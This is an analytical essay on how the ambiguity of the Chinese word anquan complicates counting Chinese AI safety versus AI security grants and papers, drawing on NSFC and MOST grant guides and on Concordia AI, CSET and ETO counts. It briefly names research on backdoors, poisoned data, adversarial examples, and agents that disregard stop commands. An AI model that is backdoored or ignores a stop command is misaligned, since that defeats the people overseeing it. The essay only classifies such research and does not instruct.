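# The Chinese word anquan and the counting of AI safety and AI security funding

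## What anquan means and what an AI anquan program may pay for

Anquan (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". It can describe an aircraft that does not crash or an airport that keeps armed passengers out. In work on artificial intelligence, it appears in the names of grant programs, technical standards and institutes, often in the compound 人工智能安全, "AI anquan". Because the word has both meanings, it is hard to tell from program names how much China spends on keeping AI systems from doing harm by accident.

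Suppose a Chinese agency gives a university three million yuan for a project titled "Key technologies for AI anquan". An analyst who keeps a table of AI safety spending has to decide whether to include the grant. The money may pay for research on why AI systems don't follow their instructions, defenses against hackers, a filter that removes political criticism from a chatbot's answers, or a study of China's dependence on foreign chips. The title fits all of these, and translating it doesn't settle the question because "AI safety" and "AI security" are both correct translations.

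### Two English words

English speakers distinguish safety from security mostly by habit, calling a smoke alarm a safety device and a door lock a security device. The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), gives aviation and nuclear engineering as typical matters of safety, where the thing itself could be faulty, and airport security and national security as cases where people fear an attack.

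The difference matters in practice because a remedy for accidents may be useless against an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that noise on the line may garble. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver can recompute to detect errors. But an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical AI system may protect its data perfectly but give biased results.

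Lin and colleagues thus divide the field by intent, while engineers of critical systems often divide it by the direction in which the harm travels. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often hostile ones, from harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), explains the same contrast to Chinese engineers and credits it to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, warns that this contrast is not a complete definition and that each kind of problem can cause the other. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes and endanger people. A maintenance password that engineers add for emergencies gives an attacker a way in.

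The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish standard definitions of both words. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product may still carry some risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Which risks are tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values.

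For security the nearest equivalent is narrower, since it concerns information only. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in its final draft of 2026, defines information security as the preservation of three properties:

- confidentiality: unauthorized people and processes cannot get at the information;
- integrity: the information is accurate and complete;
- availability: authorized users can reach it when they need it.

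Any of these can fail without an enemy. The draft's list of threats includes espionage and sabotage, but also human error, fire and flood. This agrees with Khlaaf's "conditions" in the environment and fits poorly with a division by intent.

### How Chinese narrows the word, and where that fails

Chinese writers narrow the meaning of anquan by putting another word in front of it. Engineers use 功能安全, "functional safety", to mean keeping the risk from failures in electronic control systems and vehicles at a tolerable level. Cybersecurity is 网络安全, literally "network anquan", and data security is 数据安全. Zhao points out that standards and laws have fixed these terms, as in the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

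The compound 国家安全, "national security", covers much more than the technical terms, including culture, social stability and information. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political vocabulary, treats "national security" and "state security" as two translations of one term. Article 2 of China's 2015 National Security Law covers threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty, unity and territory, the welfare of the people, and economic development. Because the law also describes the state as led by the Communist Party, *Security* concludes that state security ultimately means security for the Party.

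Even the fixed compounds do not match English terms one to one. Zhao lists three vehicle standards whose Chinese titles use 信息安全, "information anquan", where the English titles use "cybersecurity". Anquan can also need two different translations within a single title. The full Chinese title of the State Administration for Market Regulation's draft national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* contains anquan twice. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, wrote "Cybersecurity" for the first and "Safety" for the second.

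Similar things happen in French and English. ISO and IEC use the French word *sécurité* for both product safety and information security on the title pages of their own documents. In English, the definition of "safety" changes gradually in "product safety" and completely in "functional safety" or "safety belt", according to the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary.

Adding "AI" to anquan, as in 人工智能安全, does not narrow its meaning the way "data" or "national" does. In "national anquan" the state needs protecting. In "data anquan" readers can usually tell that the data do, because data seldom hurt anyone by themselves. An AI system can both do damage and suffer it, so "AI anquan" leaves open whether AI is the source of the danger or the thing in danger. The term could also cover protecting a third party, such as a government that wants protection from what a chatbot writes.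 Zhao, who would give security its own Chinese word, counts "AI safety" and "AI security" among the pairs that Chinese expresses with a single term.

In December 2024, Chinese AI companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a set of 人工智能安全承诺, "AI anquan commitments", on testing their models. The English version translates anquan as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw in the pledge a strong similarity between Chinese and international thinking about catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the researcher Alex Colville, disputes that reading and describes a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. Colville's main evidence is that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to a Chinese standard for generative AI, which lists 31 risks and puts violations of "core socialist values"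 at the top. This is good evidence that these firms knew and worked with a broad meaning of anquan, but it doesn't show which meaning they had in mind when they signed the pledge. The Chinese wording allows both interpretations.

### Four purposes

In their guide, ISO and IEC recommend replacing the words "safety" and "safe" with the objective wherever possible, for example "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". The advice also suits the Chinese word, and applying it to AI anquan gives four purposes that a project may serve. The project titles below are invented.

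| Purpose | What the work is meant to achieve | Invented project title |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Keep an AI system from causing harm through failure, misbehavior or loss of human control | "Why autonomous AI agents disregard a stop command" |
| System protection | Keep attackers from breaking into, stealing or tampering with AI models, data and networks; includes cybersecurity | "Defenses against poisoned training data in large language models" |
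| Content control | Keep an AI system from producing material that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China | "Automatic screening of chatbot answers on modern Chinese history" |
| State protection | Guard the state, the Party's rule or national control over technology | "Early warning of foreign supply cut-offs in AI chips" |

Accident prevention is close to safety in the engineering sense. System protection is what computer scientists call security, and state protection is what governments call national security. Applicants could honestly title each of the four projects "Key technologies for AI anquan."

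Neither "safety" nor "security" is a good English name for content control. A chatbot that describes Taiwan's democratization injures nobody and damages no property, so its answer is not harm in ISO and IEC's sense. In the ISO/IEC scheme, the values of society determine how much risk is tolerable, but they don't turn an unwelcome opinion into an injury, even if Chinese officials speak for those values. "Security" doesn't fit either, at least in its technical meaning, because answering a forbidden question doesn't leak a secret, change a file or stop the service.

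China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots one such question, requesting in English a list of exchange programs that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and gave a set reply about the government's efforts to preserve the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some programs and added official language about national unity. Three answers are weak evidence of how these systems behave in general, but they illustrate the category. The question was not an attack, and a list of programs would not have endangered anyone.

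Still, the boundaries of the category are blurred. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes a Chinese technical document from February 2024 that lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, which people in many countries recognize. The same document has rules on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, and a clause on the security of the hardware and software supply chain. A grant for "compliance" with such a document could pay for several purposes at once. A later draft standard also targets hate speech and bullying, which many people outside China would like a chatbot to avoid, and some of them would call that AI safety.

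Content control is also close to state protection. If state security includes culture and information, an official can fairly describe a chatbot filter as protecting the state. The two may share a motive, but they involve different work. A content control team screens what a model writes, while a state protection team might study the supply of chips.

### Unsettled English usage

A translator who knew exactly what each Chinese author meant would still have to choose between English terms that people define differently. Khlaaf observes that "safety" has many definitions within AI. Some researchers mean preventing accidental failures, while others mean alignment, the attempt to steer AI systems toward human values and goals. Khlaaf objects to calling alignment safety at all, because a system that does exactly what people want can still hurt someone.

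Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car. Its designers want it to take the appropriate lane before a turn, and that is one requirement. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two meters per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and break the second in the same maneuver. On this view, a grant for alignment research would not by itself count as safety spending, although many AI researchers would list it first. The definition of accident prevention above includes misbehavior and loss of human control, so it counts alignment research as safety work, as those researchers do.

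The larger disagreement is about whether "safety" includes preventing malicious use. Lin and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper, covered only accidents and treated security as a separate but related field. Lin and colleagues want to restore that division, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate misuse under security. Other researchers count resistance to adversarial attacks as part of AI safety. Official names are also unsettled, and the British government has changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its AI institute.

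When a user asks a chatbot for malicious code and gets it, the failure is one of safety if classified by the direction of harm, because the damage runs from the system to the world, but one of security if classified by intent, because the user meant harm. A Chinese project to prevent it might come under content control if the code is illegal material, or under system protection if the user had to defeat the model's safeguards first. Even an expert reader could not tell from the word anquan whether to count the project as safety or security.

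Lin and colleagues argue that a clear boundary would help funding agencies and foundations direct their money. It would, if the people who count the money draw the same boundary. A Chinese program might spend 40 million yuan on four projects of equal size, one for each purpose in the table. An analyst who goes by names would record 40 million yuan of AI safety funding if the translator wrote "AI Safety Program", and none if the translator wrote "AI Security Program". An analyst who goes by purpose would record 10 million if only accident prevention counts as AI safety, or 20 million if defense against attacks counts too, even with the same translation.

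## State research grants with and without the word in their titles

Chinese research funders issue a project guide (项目指南) before awarding grants. It lists the topics researchers can apply for, and usually the number of projects and the funding for each, so it is much better evidence of a program's purpose than the program's name. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, has issued guides for a program on generative AI and another on explainable AI. Neither program's name contains anquan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has a cyberspace program whose name does. Yet the clearest work on accident prevention is in the generative AI program, and MOST's guide has no topic on the behavior of AI models.

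### Basic research on generative AI

*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), an article on the English-language news site Sixth Tone, mentions a new grant program for "generative AI safety and evaluation", announced in December 2023. The phrase describes the program but is probably not its name. The best match is NSFC's guide *生成式人工智能基础研究*, "Basic Research on Generative AI". The guide has no date of issue, and only Sixth Tone gives the month of the announcement, but December is consistent with NSFC's application period of 18 to 22 January 2024.

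NSFC planned six one-year projects of 500,000 yuan each and listed six research directions. A question mark in the table means the classification is doubtful.

| Direction | Purpose | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge in generative models | Accident prevention (?) | Knowing how a model works helps engineers find faults, but NSFC wants the findings to improve reasoning |
| New, more efficient network architectures | None of the four | |
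| Efficient training and inference | State protection (?) | Mostly about cost, but includes training algorithms for Chinese hardware and software |
| Alignment of large models with values and anquan | Accident prevention (?) | May include content control |
| Automatic evaluation of generated content | Accident prevention (?) | Anquan is one of several qualities to measure, and may include political content |
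| Models for finance, education, medicine and science | None of the four | |

The direction on alignment, 大模型的价值观和安全对齐策略研究, is the strongest case. NSFC asks for techniques that fit "human value preferences" (人类价值观偏好) and make models more harmless and reliable. Most researchers in the field would call that AI safety, but a team could also spend the money on making a chatbot politically dependable. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, describes a chatbot test that covers both aims. The test, FLAMES, was made at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and checks for ordinary harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony.

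NSFC's own use of the word is ambiguous. In its introduction, NSFC says that 生成内容安全性有待提高, "the anquan of generated content needs improvement", which sounds like content control. It then promises to raise 模型全周期安全, "anquan over the model's whole life cycle", which could also include accidents and attacks. Applicants chose their own project titles and research questions, so classifying the funding requires knowing which six projects NSFC funded and what those teams did.

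### Explainable and generalizable AI

NSFC's program on 可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法, "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods", is much larger than the generative AI call. CSET has translated two of the program's guides. NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) lists 25 to 30 planned exploratory projects at about 800,000 yuan each and six to eight larger ones at about 3 million each. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists about 15 exploratory projects at 400,000 yuan each, about six projects at 3 million and about three at 8 to 12 million. If NSFC kept to these plans, direct costs for the 2023 round were 38 to 48 million yuan, more than ten times the total for the generative AI call.

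The program exists because of weaknesses in current AI. NSFC's Chinese notice *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023) lists 鲁棒性差 (poor robustness), 可解释性差 (poor explainability) and a strong dependence on data. A model lacks robustness if small changes in its input greatly change its output. It generalizes badly if it works on its training data but fails on new data. It lacks explainability if nobody can tell how it reached an answer. CSET notes that the Chinese term for explainability can also be translated as "interpretability". Each weakness can cause an accident. For example, a driving system may fail to recognize a road sign in snow, and engineers who can't explain the failure will have trouble preventing the next one.

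| Purpose | 2023 guide, 18 topics | 2025 guide, 17 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Theory of representation and generalization (?); AI that combines data with knowledge (?); human-computer interaction in specialized fields (?) | Basic theory of deep learning (?); fundamental problems of large models (?); reasoning that combines logic with deep learning (?); diagnosis of rare diseases (?) |
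| System protection | Privacy-preserving machine learning | None |
| Content control | None | None |
| State protection | None | None |
| None of the four | Training methods; differential equations and machine learning; graph neural networks; brain-inspired AI; biotechnology and medicine; scientific computing; platforms for micro-scale computing; numerical methods for differential equations; discrete optimization; perception by cooperating agents; multimodal data frameworks; scientific databases; spectroscopy and image analysis; design of large biomolecules | New architectures and pre-training; data-centric machine learning; AI in scientific fields; geometric generation; brain-inspired AI; humanlike cognitive learning; simulation scenarios; chemical reactions; virtual cells; biological components for extreme environments; large models with separate memory and reasoning; structural materials;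 an intelligent operating system |

All seven entries under accident prevention are doubtful because NSFC doesn't present any of them as a way to prevent harm. It wants better AI methods, especially for use in science, and a robust or explainable model is a better tool. The 2023 topic on generalization includes the "robustness and stability theory" of neural networks, but its stated use is to guide model design. The topic on combining data with knowledge is there because current networks are hard to explain, and the one on human-computer interaction includes explainable methods for decisions made over several rounds.

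Under basic theory, NSFC's 2025 guide includes research on how training affects a model's ability to detect inputs unlike its training data. A system with that ability could stop and call a person before making a mistake, but NSFC mentions it in a single phrase, alongside efficiency and performance. Work on large models includes their reasoning and the sudden appearance of new abilities. The logic topic is meant to make AI systems more reliable, but its method is automated proof of mathematical theorems. An explainable diagnosis would let a doctor catch an error and also make the product easier to sell.

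All seven topics belong in the bottom row under Khlaaf's preferred strict definition, which ties safety to harm. Many AI researchers would disagree. Zhou and colleagues include robustness and interpretability among the branches of safety research. Sixth Tone presents Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied how advanced models reach decisions, as one of the few people in China working on AI safety. Fu estimated that less than 30 percent of his time went to safety research, partly for lack of money. I would not accept a total for this program unless the analyst had said which definition applied.

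The 2023 topic on privacy is easier to classify as system protection, though the program it belongs to does not have anquan in its name. The topic covers computing on encrypted data and defenses against adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to fool a model) and backdoors (hidden triggers an attacker plants in a model). NSFC did not list the topic in 2025, though it may fund similar work elsewhere.

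CSET translated the same Chinese word, 主导, differently in the two years. In 2023 it wrote that the program supports China's "leading position" in international competition, and in 2025 that it supports China's "dominant position". Readers who compare the two translations might also wrongly think that NSFC had become more ambitious.

### Governing cyberspace anquan

MOST's guide *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* (2023) announces 228 million yuan of central government money for "cyberspace anquan governance". MOST refers to 19 tasks, but the main guide lists 18 topics. The nineteenth seems to be a separate competition for a project on oil and gas pipelines, worth up to 22 million yuan.

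| Purpose | Topics |
|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Intelligent driving systems (?), also under system protection |
| System protection | Internet domain names; real-time trusted identity; identity without certificates for connected devices; mathematical foundations of privacy protection; fully homomorphic encryption; personal data on mobile networks; ownership and trading of data; covert fraud and malware; testing of industrial control software; industrial wireless networks; cloud anquan; malicious traffic (?); intelligent driving systems (?); oil and gas pipeline control (?) |
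| Content control | None |
| State protection | Intelligence analysis in cyberspace; export of sensitive data (?); dark web (?); intentions of social media users (?); spread of public opinion on social media (?) |

Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, in which AI is either a tool or a program running on a protected computer. One project, for example, is on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. MOST wants it to run at least three machine-learning models, including an image recognizer that must still be right at least 90 percent of the time. The project would not make the recognizer less likely to hurt someone.

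Intelligent driving is the hardest topic to classify. MOST wants to combine 功能安全 (functional safety) with 网络安全 (cybersecurity), so the project might prevent both crashes and hacking. But nearly all of its targets concern attacks. The system must recognize at least 20 kinds, including attacks that fool the car's sensors or seize its controls. I would count the project as system protection that also prevents some accidents. The pipeline project combines the same two kinds of anquan, but the accident there would be a pipeline failure that no AI system caused.

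The topic on malicious traffic is a doubtful case because MOST includes traffic hidden by a VPN alongside ransomware and botnets. A VPN is an encrypted connection that people in China also use to reach blocked websites, so blocking it may protect a network or just stop people from reading those sites. The topic on exporting sensitive data similarly both protects the data and helps officials supervise what leaves the country.

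Two topics concern public opinion. One would detect the positions and intentions of social media users on political, economic and cultural events. The other would identify people who are easily influenced, devise at least ten strategies for spreading information, and try out the resulting platform in government departments. Neither fits content control, which covers what an AI system produces rather than what people write and read. They are closest to state protection if guarding the Party's rule includes steering public opinion. The project on intelligence analysis is a clearer case of state protection, since the Ministry of Public Security has to recommend the applicants.

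### A grant to leave out and a grant to include

A label count of AI safety grants adds up every grant with anquan in its title. This would include MOST's topic on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their identity. The topic is called 面向暗网抑制的普适性安全理论研究, which could be translated, though poorly, as "Research on a universal safety theory for suppressing the dark web". MOST planned two projects under this topic at 2 million yuan each. The researchers are to identify dark web traffic, set traps, and trace at least 10,000 users and hidden servers. The label count includes all 4 million yuan, although none of it funds work to keep AI systems from causing harm.

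The same analyst could miss a 500,000-yuan alignment project in NSFC's generative AI program, because the program is called "basic research". The name of the research direction, one level below the program, does contain anquan. But applicants wrote their own project titles, and a team could have chosen one without the word, such as "Aligning large language models with human preferences" (an invented example). Whether the analyst counts the grant therefore depends on whether they search the names of programs, directions or projects.

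### Concordia AI's judgment

Sixth Tone also reports Concordia AI's judgment that China "has yet to make a major state investment in safety research", whether through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilots. The article appeared in January 2024 and refers to a recent Concordia report. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates what is probably the same report to October 2023. If so, Concordia reached its judgment before NSFC announced the generative AI call, and Sixth Tone did not say whether the call marked a change.

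Zhou and colleagues were a little more positive in Concordia's next report, in May 2024. They wrote that national science funding had begun to pay more attention to AI safety, and listed three NSFC calls:

- 3 million yuan, with two of six research directions on safety, which matches the generative AI program;
- 20 million yuan, with one of 11 directions on safety, covering poisoned data, backdoors, adversarial samples, fairness and reliability;
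- a joint call with the company China Unicom at 2.6 million yuan per project, with one of 19 directions on speech synthesis, including value alignment and bias.

Zhou and colleagues define AI safety as covering broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, from both misuse and accidents. They exclude autonomous weapons and most of AI security, including the protection of model weights, data and buildings. They concentrate on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as biology. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, they translate 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security". This definition comes from the 2024 report, and I assume the earlier judgment rested on something similar.

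The definition goes beyond accident prevention to include resistance to adversarial attacks. That explains why the list includes the second call, which I would put mostly under system protection. Its description is close to NSFC's 2023 topic on privacy, and Zhou and colleagues mention similar calls in 2022 and 2023, so it may be a later round of the explainable AI program. They were also generous in counting the generative AI call's whole direction on automatic evaluation as safety, since NSFC wanted to measure factual accuracy, usefulness and logic too.

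Even on this generous count, the sums were small, so the judgment was reasonable for early 2024, but it depends heavily on the definition. Someone who read anquan as "security" could cite MOST's 228 million yuan as evidence that the state had already made a major investment. Concordia would answer that protecting domain names isn't AI safety, and I think that is right. Concordia works to build up AI safety research in China, so it has some interest in showing that the field lacks money, but its list is detailed enough for readers to disagree. Concordia doesn't say how much money would count as "major".

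A later NSFC call weakens the judgment somewhat. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024) describes a call from November 2024 for 10 to 15 projects, worth 35 million yuan in all, to run through 2025 and 2026. Each project would get 2 to 3 million yuan, four to six times as much as in the generative AI program. Three of the 12 topics concern governance and anquan:

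- evaluating trustworthy interaction between people and machines, which may prevent accidents;
- the theory of "intrinsic security and controllability" in models, which could be accident prevention, system protection or both;
- recognizing generated content and aligning it with ethical values, which could be accident prevention or content control.

NYU Shanghai's English page uses "governance and safety" in the summary but "Governance and Security" as the name of the research area, presumably for the same Chinese word. An analyst searching the page for "safety" would find it in the goals but not in the list of what NSFC would fund.

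I see less change after that. NSFC's 2025 guide for explainable AI has no topic on alignment or loss of control. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes an NSFC call that emphasizes AI for scientific discovery, including generative AI for fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and offers modest funding per project. These calls show what NSFC wanted from AI in science, but NSFC could still fund safety through a separate call.

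The national major project on new-generation AI is the largest uncertainty. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) reports that the project office released its guidelines in November 2025, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* announces a first round for 2026. Either round could include a substantial safety program. I would therefore cite Concordia's judgment with its date, and not as a description of China in 2026.

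### What outsiders can check

NSFC is unusually open for a Chinese funder. For finished projects with a final report, its public database gives the title, lead researcher, institution, dates, amount and abstract. Researchers usually print the grant number in their papers, and anyone can look it up in the database. Grant 61070026, for example, paid 350,000 yuan from 2011 to 2013 for a project called 面向高速网络内容安全处理的专用系统结构. The title could describe a computer design for processing network content securely, or one for processing that keeps the content itself acceptable. A reader who has the abstract has a fair chance of telling which is meant.

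This record is limited because it comes late. The generative AI projects were due to end in February 2025, so their final records may already be available. The exploratory projects from the 2023 explainable AI guide run until the end of 2026, and the larger ones until the end of 2027. Projects from the 2025 guide run until 2028 or 2029. Until these projects end, outsiders have only the guides, which give planned amounts and topics, and whatever the researchers publish.

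MOST provides much less information. Its cyberspace guide is marked 仅国家科技管理信息系统注册用户登录可见, "visible only to registered users who log in", although a Chinese University of Hong Kong website has a copy. The guide gives a total for the call and fixed amounts for a few types of project, but not a budget for every topic. MOST has no public database of abstracts like NSFC's, so an analyst often has to classify its grants by title, the method for which the word anquan causes the most trouble.

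NSFC's 2023 instructions for General Program applications forbid classified or sensitive information (涉密信息或敏感信息), and universities have to check for it. Researchers with a sensitive project on protecting the state must either leave out the sensitive part or look for funding elsewhere. A count based on NSFC abstracts would therefore probably underestimate research on protecting the state, however carefully the analyst read them.

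## Counting research by subject instead of by label

An analyst can avoid the ambiguity of anquan by classifying each project by what it studies instead of by the words in its title. Researchers have made at least three subject counts of this kind that include China. All three count papers, not funding, but anyone who counts grants needs the same kind of rule for classifying them.

Keyword searches cause trouble even in English. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* identifies "safety" and "security" as generic search terms that create problems, and uses citations instead. Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other, even when their titles use different terms for it.

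### Clusters of papers

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations to look for safety research worldwide. They defined AI safety as technical research that tries to identify and avoid unintended behavior in AI systems. They looked for three kinds: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. Their source was CSET's Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters according to who cites whom. They worked in four steps:

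1. They took search terms from three overviews of the field, including "adversarial example", "fail-safe", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "AI alignment". They left out terms that were too broad, such as "distributional shift".
2. They kept the clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and removed those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and health records. That left 13.
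4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and dropped clusters in which less than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters were left, with 15,197 papers.

Neither "safety" nor "security" was a search term by itself, but "machine learning security" was. A paper containing none of the search terms could still be included through its citations. As a check, Toner and Acharya searched again with Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters. The natural translation of "machine learning security" is 机器学习安全, which also means "machine learning safety", so the Chinese search term was ambiguous, though this apparently didn't affect the results.

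The eight clusters contain some irrelevant papers. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 84 percent. This figure is rough because Toner and Acharya give two different shares for some clusters. One cluster of 1,352 papers is 81 percent relevant in their main text and 56 percent in their appendix. The gap is larger than their stated ten-point margin of error, but the cluster passes the 40 percent test with either figure.

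The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers or 29 percent of the total, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. Another cluster mixes adversarial examples with poisoned data and backdoors. Much of this research is about protecting systems. The search terms don't cover privacy or content filtering, so papers on those subjects could be counted only if they ended up in a cluster about another subject.

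Toner and Acharya chart China's output without giving a total. The United States led in all three areas. China's growth was most noticeable in robustness, where attacks and defenses dominate and Chinese output grew quickly between 2018 and 2020. China lagged far behind in interpretability and was third in reward learning, after the United States and the European Union. The study is now mainly of historical interest because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the original clusters no longer exist, though Toner and Acharya list the closest match for each.

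### Concordia AI's database

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese technical papers on AI safety. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the database includes papers and preprints from April 2023 onward to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The papers must study frontier models, mainly large models or models for scientific research. This restriction makes the inclusion rule easier to apply, but it leaves out many relevant papers on smaller models, including much of the work on interpretability.

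The categories come largely from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. They are alignment, robustness, monitoring (which includes testing and interpretability) and "systemic safety", which covers cyberattacks, misuse of AI in science, deepfake detection and watermarks. The database includes research on adversarial attacks if the target is a frontier model, such as a paper on images that fool GPT-4V and Google's Bard.

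The treatment of privacy is less clear. *The State of AI Safety in China* excludes data security but counts "unlearning" as alignment. Unlearning makes a trained model forget something, and developers can use it to remove personal data. The report has no category for content filtering, but it could still count a paper on political content as a test of a model's values, as it did with the FLAMES test, which includes questions on harmony.

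Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reports that the number of Chinese papers rose from about seven a month in 2023 to 18 a month in 2024. The number of "key" research groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. A group qualifies if one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Some of the increase may come from the longer counting period, since groups had 20 months to reach three papers in the December count and 13 in the May count. Concordia AI announced a 2026 edition of its main report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026, so the 2024 figures are not its latest.

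### A count by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, compares countries. It defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems.

ETO's *Documentation* explains how ETO used the definition to count articles. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently judged 256 of these and agreed with the first reader on 75 percent. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly based on keywords, venues and dates, and used them to train a model that classifies articles. In a test against the human judgments, the model was right about 73.1 percent of the articles it marked as AI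 safety, and it found 79.8 percent of the AI safety articles in the test.

ETO counts work on adversarial inputs as AI safety research. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes AI that detects intruders in computer networks, because there AI is only a tool for solving another field's problem. ETO doesn't mention content filtering. Its coders have to infer what a system's makers intended, and they assume that nobody intends an illegal result. A coder could therefore count a Chinese chatbot filter as AI safety, because it prevents output that is illegal in China. Another coder could exclude it, because ETO's test is what "a reasonable third party would condemn", and many third parties wouldn't condemn a chatbot for discussing Taiwan.

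The latest data on ETO's *AI safety* page show 6,772 articles from China for 2019 to 2024 (12 percent of the world total) and 11,829 from the United States (21 percent). An article counts once for every country where one of its authors works. China is ahead on ETO's separate pages for two related subjects, *Adversarial machine learning* and *AI + information privacy*.

| Subject, 2019–2024 | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
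|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6,772 | 11,829 | 57% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 8,984 | 6,064 | 148% |
| AI and information privacy | 1,781 | 1,255 | 142% |

The three subjects overlap by an unknown amount, so adding the rows would count some articles more than once. Even so, counting more security work as AI safety would probably reduce the American lead. The second row is puzzling because adversarial inputs already count as AI safety, yet China has at least 2,212 articles on adversarial machine learning that are not in its AI safety total. ETO seems to assign this topic by a different method, which compares each article with the text of Wikipedia entries. That method may pick up articles on generative adversarial networks, a technique for making images that has "adversarial" in its name but isn't an attack. If so, the English word "adversarial" has caused the same kind of error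 as anquan.

Comparisons over time need care too. The United States had 40 percent of the articles in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, and 30 percent in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023. China had 12 percent in both, as it does now. Thirty percent of the roughly 45,000 articles in the second edition is about 13,500, more than the 11,829 American articles in the current edition, even though American output was growing. Changes in the data must therefore explain at least part of the drop in the American share. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) mentions more accurate information on where authors work.

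The figure for China also leaves out articles with no English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, the website that carries these pages, says this is because ETO has largely lost access to Chinese-language publications. Toner and Acharya still had data from China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database of journals. Relying on English brings back the translation problem, because a Chinese author who writes an English abstract has to choose "safety" or "security" for anquan. ETO's documentation doesn't list the keywords in its rules, so outsiders can't tell whether that choice affects the result.

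ETO's total works out to more than 1,100 Chinese articles a year, while Concordia AI's monthly rate implies roughly 200 for 2024. Neither count selects articles by the word anquan, and both include work on adversarial attacks. Most of the difference probably comes from Concordia AI's restriction to frontier models and ETO's broad definition, with some from errors by ETO's model.

### How far off a label count can be

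Two numbers describe the errors in a label count. Precision is the share of labeled grants that belong in the count, and recall is the share of belonging grants that carry the label. Multiplying the label count by precision removes the grants that don't belong. Dividing the result by recall adds the ones that the label missed:

true total = label count × precision ÷ recall

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 Chinese AI grants have anquan in their titles. Of these, 20 are for accident prevention, 45 for system protection, 25 for content control and 10 for state protection. Another 30 grants for accident prevention don't have the word in their titles. If the count should include only accident prevention, precision is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. Of the 50 grants for accident prevention, 20 have the word in their titles, so recall is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. The true total is 100 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4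 = 50, half the label count.

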